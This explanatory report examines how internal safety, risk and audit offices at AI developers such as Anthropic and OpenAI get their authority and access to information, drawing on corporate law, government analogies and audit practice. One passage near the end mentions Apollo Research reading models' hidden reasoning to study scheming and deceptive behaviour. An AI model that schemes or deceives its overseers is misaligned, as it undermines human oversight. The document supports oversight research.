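# The powers of internal safety and audit offices at AI companies

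## What internal oversight offices do at AI developers

Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new AI model, someone has to test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon. Someone also has to check that the tests were sound and that the company followed its own safety rules. An oversight office is any officer, team or committee inside the company whose job is to check other teams' work in this way. Unlike a government regulator or an outside firm hired to examine a model, it is part of the company it checks.

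An internal safety team's position within the company can make it hard to get the information or time it needs. Suppose the team is reviewing a model two weeks before launch and asks the training team for its records of abandoned tests. The training team replies that the records are confidential, or that nobody has time to collect them. Or suppose the safety team has already seen enough to worry and asks for a month's delay, but the product team refuses. These teams all work for the same chief executive, and the safety team can't secure the records or the delay just by being right about the risk.

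The rules for internal safety disputes come largely from the company. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous, what safeguards they call for and who decides. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers can and do rewrite these documents. Anthropic put five versions into force between February and July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

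When a company rewrites its safety policy, it can change what its oversight office has to enforce. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of other companies from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. An officer at Anthropic who wants to hold a launch can therefore no longer argue that the company has committed to meet the stricter standard in all circumstances.

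### Four kinds of office

Specialist safety and risk teams, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team, do most of the daily work. They run tests, study how a model might cause harm and propose safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, would be head of preparedness. The job listing made the holder responsible for ensuring that OpenAI develops and deploys its systems safely, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). That responsibility does not in itself give the holder a right to overrule anyone.

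Some developers also name a responsible officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees whether the work has enough resources, receives reports of noncompliance and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. When Anthropic's experts finish a risk report (a published assessment of the dangers its models pose), the RSO and the chief executive together decide whether it is adequate and what follows for development and deployment.

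In corporate governance, internal audit is a unit that tests whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors, not to the managers it examines. People often use the term more loosely for any check that a company performs on itself, including its own engineers' tests of a model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the stricter sense, as does the rest of this report. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that assessment is.

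Directors may also form their own committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board. On 29 April 2026, the trust gained the right to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026).

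The table places the main offices at five companies. A dash means that the source does not give the point.

| Office | Level | Reports to | Advises or decides | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Designated employee | Shares decisions with the board and the LTBT | Decides, jointly with the chief executive | July 2026, Anthropic |
| Anthropic: safety and risk committee | Board committee | Full board | — | October 2026, The Standard |
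| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees outside management | — | Approves outside reviewers and certain risk reports; otherwise receives briefings and gives advice | July 2026, Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Staff group drawn from several teams | Company leadership | Advises | Announced 2023, Schuett |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the Foundation's board | Foundation's board | Oversees safety and security | 2026 |
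| Google DeepMind: Responsibility and Safety Council | Company council | — | —; mostly concerned with the company's AI ethics principles | 2024, Schuett |
| Microsoft: Aether Committee | Ethics board | — | Advises | 2022 |
| Microsoft and Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent): internal audit | Company-wide unit | Board, normally through its audit committee | Reports findings; does not decide on releases | 2022 |
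| Meta: Oversight Board | Ethics board | — | Rules on users' posts, not on AI models | 2022 |

The Google, Microsoft and Meta entries are several years old, and those companies may well have reorganised since. Among the offices listed, Anthropic's RSO is the only individual with a formal share in the decision to release a model, but the policy's procedures contain no rule for resolving disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive. The board and the trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the danger other developers already create.

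### The three lines model

Banks and many other listed companies classify internal oversight offices using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line is the operating teams, who make the product and manage the risks it creates. The second line is specialists who help the operating teams, monitor them and challenge their judgment. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

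*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes where an AI company's staff would fall within the three lines. Research leads and product managers belong in the first line, under the executives in charge of research and product development, because the people who build a system are closest to its risks. Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff belong in the second, ideally with a chief risk officer as the single person accountable for the process. Lawyers fall in the first line instead if they are responsible for ensuring compliance rather than only advising through written opinions, because they are then part of the operation. Schuett thought that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could also count as second-line specialists, but generally advised companies against this because such teams rarely see managing risk as their responsibility.

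The RSO fits this scheme awkwardly because approving a deployment is a management decision, while overseeing compliance and taking complaints about it are second-line work. Someone who has approved a launch is badly placed to hear a complaint that the launch broke the policy. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff send complaints to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, a board member must be among those who can receive it.

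In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75 per cent of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and banks that used it still had scandals. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. Several studies link it to stronger controls and to fraud prevention. One survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the sample was small and the managers' perceptions may not reflect a real fall in risk.

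Critics of the model have also described ways it fails, two of which bear directly on AI developers. Second-line staff often work too closely with the people who earn the profits and come to share their appetite for risk. They may also fail to notice that they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. A safety team in that position could approve an AI model in good faith without learning that the abandoned tests existed.

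### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett's argument for a third line at AI developers starts with the weak evidence that directors receive. Methods for assessing AI risk are young, and nobody can test a model for every dangerous ability. The people who evaluate a model during training are often the ones who built it, and they have reasons to want it finished. A pause under the safety framework would cost the company a great deal, so everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Directors outside management work part-time and depend on executives for information. They could therefore approve a launch believing that the company had followed its framework when it had not.

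An internal audit team would start by examining the company's own tests. It would ask how the company chose which abilities to look for, sit in when researchers discuss worrying results, and compare what the framework requires with what staff did. It would report its findings directly to the board. Schuett adds a less common task, which is receiving reports from employees who fear retaliation from their own managers. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe could go to someone independent of the research lead without sending sensitive details outside the company.

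In October 2024 Anthropic reported on its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy during the policy's first year. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It deserves credit for publishing the lapses, and the longer interval may have been sensible. But Anthropic was judging its own lapses and relaxing a schedule it had failed to meet. An internal auditor who answered to the board could have given the directors a separate opinion on both decisions.

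Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction. Researchers may find it bureaucratic, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. Schuett replies that haste can be expensive too, citing the fall of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that a botched launch can be expensive, but not that auditors would have caught the mistakes. A company could still reasonably fear losing months to a rival.

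The second concession, that senior management can capture internal audit, is more damaging. Executives find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and Schuett describes staying independent as a continuing struggle for every such team. Schuett's main remedy is outside auditors and testers. They help, but they know less about the company and usually see it only at intervals, which were the original reasons for wanting an internal team.

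The third limit is that audits depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. The profession developed around financial accounts, and there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer when Schuett wrote. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, offer a partial solution. They distinguish audits of the model from audits of the systems around it, such as access controls, and from audits of governance, such as who may override a safety decision. Auditing a model requires scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly. Governance changes more slowly and can be audited with ordinary audit skills, so a developer could start there. Even so, a yearly audit would fall about three releases behind, since Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly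 110 days.

Schuett noted in 2022 that all large technology companies seemed to have internal audit teams, citing Microsoft and Alphabet, but added that these teams often neglected the risks AI poses to society. As of 2024, Schuett had found no such teams at specialist AI developers, judging from public information. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that assurance (evidence-backed statements that a company's controls are adequate) covered developers' governance or compliance with their safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance but lets them choose the form.

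Anthropic comes closest on paper to having an internal audit team. Its July 2026 policy commits the company to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy and a third-party review about once a year. But the policy does not specify who conducts the internal reviews or whether they report to the board, and the third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe. Anthropic may also acquire an internal audit team by going public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October in order to sell shares to the public, and public companies commonly keep auditors to test their financial controls. Unless those auditors also examine model evaluations and release decisions, Anthropic would be in the same position as the large technology companies Schuett described in 2022.

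The share sale also gave investors a reason to care about these arrangements. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged them to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. That depends less on an office's title than on where its authority comes from, who can revoke it, what information the office can demand, and whether it can stop a launch or only object. It also depends on whether the office's head can lose the job or the budget for objecting, and on who decides when another team or the chief executive refuses to comply.

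## Where authority comes from in a company and in a government office

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Authority in a Delaware corporation starts with the shareholders, who elect the directors. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. Shareholders normally cannot order the company to delay a model, but they can elect different directors, who might decide differently.

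In a start-up, a handful of investors may hold most of the votes. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms ask for board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights such as vetoes over some large decisions. In one Delaware case it cites, a single firm owned more than 65 per cent of a start-up and controlled its board. A safety team brings in no money and normally gets no board seat.

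Most directors are part-time, so they appoint a chief executive and lend that person most of their power to run the company. The chief executive lends parts of it to the heads of research, product and safety, who lend parts of theirs to their teams. Power lent this way is called delegated authority, and the superior who lent it can normally take it back.

Suppose a chief executive announces by memo that no model will launch without the signature of the head of safety, and the company follows this rule for a year. Then the head of safety refuses to sign for a model that the company needs for its quarterly results, and the chief executive sends a second memo making the signature a recommendation instead of a requirement. The chief executive has probably broken no rule of corporate law. The head of safety may resign, and newspapers may report the quarrel, but the company can still launch the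 model.

If the board had made the signature rule, the second memo could not cancel it, and the chief executive would have to ask the directors to do so. That protects the head of safety somewhat better, though the chief executive meets the directors regularly and controls much of what they read. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger written position than most safety staff, but that position rests on a company policy that Anthropic has rewritten several times in 2026.

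### Offices that Congress creates

A US federal department has a chain of command too, running from the president through the department's head to the staff. But Congress can place an office inside that chain and set its duties in a statute that the officials above it cannot amend. The usual example is an inspector general, who heads an audit and investigation office within a department. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the department's head has general supervision over the inspector general but usually may not stop an audit. Congress funds the office, and the inspector general reports to the department's head and, at least twice a year, to Congress.

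Civil service law protects the career staff in an inspector general's office. A manager who wants to dismiss an auditor normally has to show cause, and the auditor can appeal to a separate board. Inspectors general have less protection, because the president can remove them after notifying Congress.

An energy secretary who wanted the inspector general to stop examining nuclear laboratories could not simply order it. The secretary would have to get Congress to change the statute, or persuade the president to replace the inspector general and hope that the successor would not continue the examinations. The statute protects the inspector general's freedom to investigate and report. The inspector general can also recommend remedies, but the secretary may decline them.

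Some agencies are more independent of the president. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is funded by interest on the government securities it owns, so Congress does not set its budget. Caputo (2024) points out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that a president who directly controlled the Federal Reserve might overstimulate the economy before every election. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, wants AI developers to give their safety staff some of the same job and budget protections.

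The table sets a typical oversight office at an AI developer beside a federal office that has its own statute.

| | Office at an AI developer | Federal office with its own statute, such as an inspector general's |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | A memo, company policy or board resolution | An act of Congress |
| Who can abolish it | Whoever created it, or anyone above them | Congress, by passing another act |
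| Who funds it | Management, within a budget that the board approves | Congress, usually by annual appropriation |
| Whom it answers to | A manager or the chief executive, and sometimes a board committee | The head of the department, the president and Congress |
| Records duties | Company policy settles most of what staff keep, apart from what particular laws, contracts or lawsuits require | Staff must preserve records under the Federal Records Act, and the public can request many of them under the Freedom of Information Act |
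| Access to courts | The office has no legal existence apart from the company and cannot sue it; shareholders sometimes can | People whom an agency's decision harms can often challenge it; the office itself can rarely sue its own department |

Day to day, the number of superiors an office has probably matters most. If the secretary ignores an inspector general, the inspector general can take the matter to a committee of Congress as part of the job. An engineer at an AI developer who takes a complaint outside the company may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, unless a whistleblower law applies. Courts offer both kinds of office limited help, because judges usually decline to settle disputes within an organisation.

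### Rivalry and unified command

Neal Katyal, then a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in a 2006 essay, *Internal Separation of Powers*, that a government should set some of its own offices against each other. The US constitution relies on Congress to check the president, but Katyal thought Congress had largely stopped doing so, particularly on national security after the attacks of September 2001. So he looked for a substitute inside the executive branch.

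Katyal wanted departments to have overlapping responsibilities, so that the State and Defense Departments would both give the president a view on the same question. A second agency would have to review certain decisions. Career officials would keep their protection against dismissal, departments would report to Congress, and an impartial official would settle disputes between agencies. This design helps because officials have to defend a plan to people who did not write it and have a different boss. For example, someone at State may know that an ally won't cooperate when everyone at Defense assumes it will.

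An AI developer could have two teams under different executives test the same model, which would partly copy the way government departments challenge each other. OpenAI's arrangement, as Caputo described it in 2024, was closer to a single chain of reporting. The Preparedness team sent its findings to the Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend doing nothing if it did not see a danger that the team saw. Developers also lack many of the protections that let government departments disagree safely. The State and Defense departments each have their own statutes and budgets, whereas a chief executive can quickly merge two testing teams.

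Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that a single executive can act quickly and keep secrets, and that the public knows whom to blame. When several people share a decision, he argued, each can blame the others.

Both of Hamilton's points apply to companies. If someone is stealing a trained model, the company needs one person who can order the servers off at once. And if Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a release together and it goes badly, outsiders may struggle to learn which of them pressed for it. Caputo concedes that stronger safety teams might weaken what Hamilton called "energy in the executive", and would use up money that could go towards delivering AI's benefits. The Supreme Court has also moved in Hamilton's direction, notably in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), which ruled against the independence of the US consumer finance regulator.

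Caputo replies that the executive branch at least works for the public, whereas an AI developer also seeks profit, which can conflict with its public mission. This is a fair answer to the concern about loyalty, but it doesn't address the problem of blame. A company could reduce that problem by recording who recommended what. Speed is less of a concern for a planned launch than for a theft, because a launch usually leaves time for a second opinion.

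### Weak government offices and entrenched company powers

Many government offices have no more protection than the head of safety in the example. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without a statute specific to it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. Even a statute may not protect an office's staff. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to cut nearly everyone from its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which Congress had created.

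Companies can put some powers outside a chief executive's control. Section 141(a) lets the charter depart from the usual rule that the board manages the company, and changing a charter normally requires a board vote and then a shareholder vote. A charter can also create a special class of shares whose holder elects particular directors. If the holder is a trust, another document governs how the trustees vote and who can replace them.

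Unequal voting rights are now common. In 2025, 41 per cent of US companies going public had more than one class of share, against about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years, according to figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Founders mostly use them to keep control, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also given voting rights to bodies whose stated job is to protect a mission.

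Both developers are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets directors accept a costly delay but does little to force them to. Generally, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it. According to Lovely (2025), in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, legal scholars could find no case as of May 2025 in which a court had held a Delaware company liable for failing its public benefit.

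### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and until 2025 the nonprofit's board directly controlled the business. The company's operating agreement put its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In a letter of 15 May 2025 that Lovely obtained, OpenAI's lawyers defended a plan to convert the business into a public benefit corporation. Under the plan, the nonprofit would elect and dismiss the new company's directors but would no longer run the company. Tyler Whitmer, of the campaign group Not for Private Gain, called that "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had before.

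OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had negotiated its terms. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, which restores part of the old duty. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee also has its own powers over releases. OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

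The Foundation has the formal power to replace the whole board that supervises the chief executive. But when the new structure took effect, the Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members, and Altman sat on both. The main exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, who attended the company's board only as an observer. A Foundation vote to remove the company's directors would therefore have required most of them to vote for their own removal.

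The Foundation also has a financial reason to want OpenAI to prosper, since it took a stake of about 26 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* describes the restructured OpenAI as mainly a business that generates income, whose surplus can pay for a nonprofit parent's charitable work. A long halt to releases could reduce the money the Foundation has for grants. Anthropic's trustees don't face that conflict, because their trust has no economic stake in the company.

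### What Anthropic's trust can do after the share sale

Anthropic phased in its Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose directors. In 2023 the trustees could choose one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to two and then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By October 2026 they could fill four of the board's seven seats.

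Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote that day in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the sale raised the question of who can refuse when profit and safety conflict. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that the revised prospectus kept the trust's board majority in place. The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no expiry date and lets it elect and remove most of the directors, but gives it no general vote on other shareholder business.

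A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on that other business, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders split the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares Anthropic sells. Each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use the share. If a majority of them can't agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg reports that the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three founders remain, two of them could therefore control a majority of the general vote.

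The trustees do not run Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit). To remove Dario Amodei, they would need directors willing to vote for it, replacing some of the present ones if necessary, and those directors would have to win the board vote. Trustees could try to stop a launch the same way, but the process is slow, and the trust normally hears of a release decision only afterwards. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about some other steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

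The trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. So for about five months the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one, though it could have regained it by appointing a director.

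In its prospectus, Anthropic says that the trust's directors will form a majority of the board's "authorized" members, which means a majority of the seats, but not necessarily of the directors serving at a given time.

Others can change the trust itself. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees get their own class of shares, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who could overrule the trust include the managers it exists to check, since two of the seven founders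 are the chief executive and the president.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders leave, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. In late October its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was empty. Reuters reports that after the founders' share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, a structure that companies once used to slow hostile takeovers.

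### Tallarita's doubt

According to Caputo's account of Roberto Tallarita's argument, OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to shield their governance from the pressure for profit and to limit the chief executive's power. Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, doubts that such structures can restrain the profit motive. He thinks an internal safety team will survive only if something in the company's basic structure can check the chief executive, and he doubts that either company's design is strong enough.

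A trust or foundation that elects a company's directors controls only the board, and the company also needs researchers, who own shares, and investors willing to supply more money. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run an AI company without its employees.

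Anthropic's spending commitments create similar pressure. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion for computing power, against $131 billion in hand. Directors who held back new models for a year would still have to find much of that money. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus includes a warning to investors that the company may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to later complain about a pause, but does not oblige Anthropic to pause.

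The share sale has mixed effects on this problem. Public shareholders cannot vote out the board, so a fund that dislikes a delay can do little except sell. The founders can ignore a bad quarter, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. This mostly protects the founders' judgment from investors, but it does not protect a safety officer from the founders, and a falling share price would still affect employees through their pay.

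*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that such guardians may also do too much. It compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the brand's licence in Israel. Boycotts of Unilever and several lawsuits followed.

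In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, against the wishes of Ben & Jerry's directors. Fried and Reiter's summary for EIN Presswire treats OpenAI in 2023 as a second case of guardians who harmed investors and set back their own mission. These are only two cases, and both also fit Tallarita's view, since the side with the commercial power got its way at each company. Fried and Reiter think the risk of such a fight can explain why Anthropic's designers let a supermajority of investors remove the trustees. But if that power survives in its original form, investors could use it to remove trustees for doing their job, if insisting on safety cost the investors enough money.

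## The power to obtain information

Anthropic's trustees can elect directors who would replace the chief executive, and the OpenAI Foundation can remove the company's whole board. But neither body has reason to use its power if it never hears about a dangerous test result. Similarly, a safety officer who must sign off on a launch has no reason to refuse if the training team doesn't report the tests it abandoned.

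The power to obtain information comes before the others because an office that has a veto but lacks the facts will use the veto rarely, or on the wrong launches. Even with no other power, an office that can get the facts can at least warn someone who can act on them.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over the decision. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information.

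Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who works for the principal. Take the board as the principal and management as the agent. They have to choose one of several possible projects, or none. Nobody can tell the projects apart without studying them, and at least one would be a disaster for both sides, so a party that knows nothing prefers doing nothing to picking at random. The model uses these variables:

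- $B$ is the board's gain from the project it would like best, and $\alpha B$ is its gain from management's favourite. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the two sides want similar things.
- $b$ is management's gain from its own favourite, and $\beta b$ is its gain from the board's.
- $E$ is the probability that the board learns what every project is worth, and $e$ is the same probability for management.
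- $g_P(E)$ and $g_A(e)$ are the costs of the effort that the board and management put into finding out.

If the board learns the facts, it picks its own favourite and gains $B$. If only management learns them, management proposes its favourite, and the board accepts because $\alpha B$ is better than nothing. If neither side learns anything, they do nothing. The board's expected payoff is therefore

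$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

and management's is

$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_A(e)$$

Suppose $B$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, and that the board has a 10 per cent chance of learning the facts while management has a 90 per cent chance. The board makes the choice itself in 10 per cent of cases. Management's proposal goes through in 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), and nothing happens in the other 9 per cent. Before costs, the board can expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.81 × 0.6 × 100 = 58.6. The board has full power to veto management's proposals but vetoes none of them, and this happens without management lying or breaking any rules.

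The model can be extended to cover safety. Suppose the board's gain of 60 from management's favourite is an average across launches, nine in ten of which are worth 80 to the board while the tenth does it 120 of harm. The board would veto the harmful launch if it could identify it. If it can't, it does better by approving every launch, for an average of 60, than by blocking them all, for zero, so the harmful launch is approved too. The average falls below zero only if the harmful launch would do more than 720 of harm. In that case, the board should block every launch until management gives it more information. This is the reasoning behind requiring a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

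An oversight office can help by raising the board's chance of learning the facts. If that chance rose to 50 per cent and nothing else changed, the board's expected payoff would rise from 58.6 to 77. But Aghion and Tirole point out that management gains less from studying projects when the board is likely to overrule it, so it studies them less. If management's effort costs $be^2/2$, its best choice is $e = 1 - E$, and its own chance of learning the facts drops from 90 to 50 per cent. The board's expected payoff is then 65, before the cost of its inquiries, so oversight adds 6.4 instead of 18.4. At an AI developer, a research team might similarly skip a test whose result could delay its launch.

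In the model, the board obtains information through its own effort. In a real company, management partly determines how much effort that takes. An inquiry is easy if staff must produce records within two days, but a part-time director may give up if every request has to go through the chief executive.

### What access consists of

The simplest kind of access is to documents such as test reports, minutes and messages. The office needs the originals because a summary written for a reviewer contains only what its author chose to include, and because a director who doubts management's account may want to see the approval records, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI.

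To find out how a system actually works, the office needs access to the live system and its logs, since documents show only how people think it works. Gomez and colleagues suggest, for example, checking cryptographically that the model customers are using is the one that was safety-tested. If it isn't, the company has released a model it never tested, and the people who wrote the test report may not know.

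Staff also know things nobody has written down, such as which procedures people skip near a deadline. An engineer will probably say less about this with a manager in the room. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

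Requests for information can miss facts that the office does not know exist. A duty on staff to report bad news without being asked covers these facts. The duty probably works best when it names a specific event, for example by requiring engineers to tell the office the same day if a safeguard has been off for an hour. If staff are told only to report "serious problems", they will honestly disagree about what is serious.

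Requests for information need deadlines because a team can defeat a request by delaying its response. If a review starts two weeks before launch, records that arrive in the third week are too late to inform the launch decision. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues recommend for sudden problems take six to eight weeks.

A team must also face a consequence for refusing a request for information or giving a false answer. The company can discipline the person responsible, but a chief executive may not want to punish a valued researcher over a late reply. It may be easier to treat missing evidence as a failed check and delay the launch until the records arrive, which gives the product team a reason to find them. This only works if someone has the power to delay the launch.

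### Four classes of information

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an internal auditor might need into four classes, which they take from an earlier proposal for outside reviews of safety frameworks.

| Class | Examples | What auditors can test with it | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Who is supposed to decide what | Low |
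| Procedural | Operating procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | Whether a safeguard's design is adequate | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff do what the procedures require | Medium to high |
| Technical | Model weights, system logs, evaluation results, code | Whether safeguards work on the real system | Highest |

With only the structural and procedural classes, auditors can report that the rules exist and look sensible, but not that anyone follows them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017, when attackers got in through known weaknesses it had not patched. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where auditors who looked at actual practice found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

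Reviewers with limited access can still draw limited conclusions. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of ability. METR had only documentation, without the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That was enough to recommend improvements to the method, but not to vouch for the results.

Auditors distinguish "reasonable assurance", which needs sufficient evidence, from "limited assurance", which they can give on less evidence. Gomez and colleagues want auditors who cannot get technical access to offer only limited assurance and to explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. The board then at least knows what the auditors could not verify.

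A developer has serious reasons to keep technical information from its auditors. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A description of how those safeguards work can help an attacker bypass them, and training methods are valuable trade secrets. Each additional person with access is also someone a rival or a foreign government could bribe.

Gomez and colleagues argue that a company can restrict how auditors see sensitive material instead of refusing to show it. In their tiered scheme, general auditors get read-only access to policies, personnel files and financial records through ordinary company systems. A smaller group of technical evaluators can examine model weights, records of simulated attacks and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

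The technical group works in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network and no way to export data. The company switches off the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the evaluators do. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, evaluators would have to go to a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

A company can also limit the duration of access and the number of queries. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, read the normally hidden reasoning of the models o3 and o4-mini. Apollo could inspect enough to study scheming, but a limit on queries makes it hard to extract material in bulk.

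Arrangements such as clean rooms and time-limited sessions address most of the worry about leaks for an internal office, whose members already work inside the company's security. But if the audited team chooses which logs go into the clean room, the auditors may never see the tests it abandoned. The auditors need a full index of what exists, and preferably someone outside the audited team to retrieve what they select. They may also discover on the last day of a time-limited session that they needed a different log.

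### Auditors and inspectors general

According to Gomez and colleagues, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards*, published in January 2024, call for auditors to have unrestricted access to the data, records, systems, property and personnel that their work requires. The board and senior management are supposed to make that possible.

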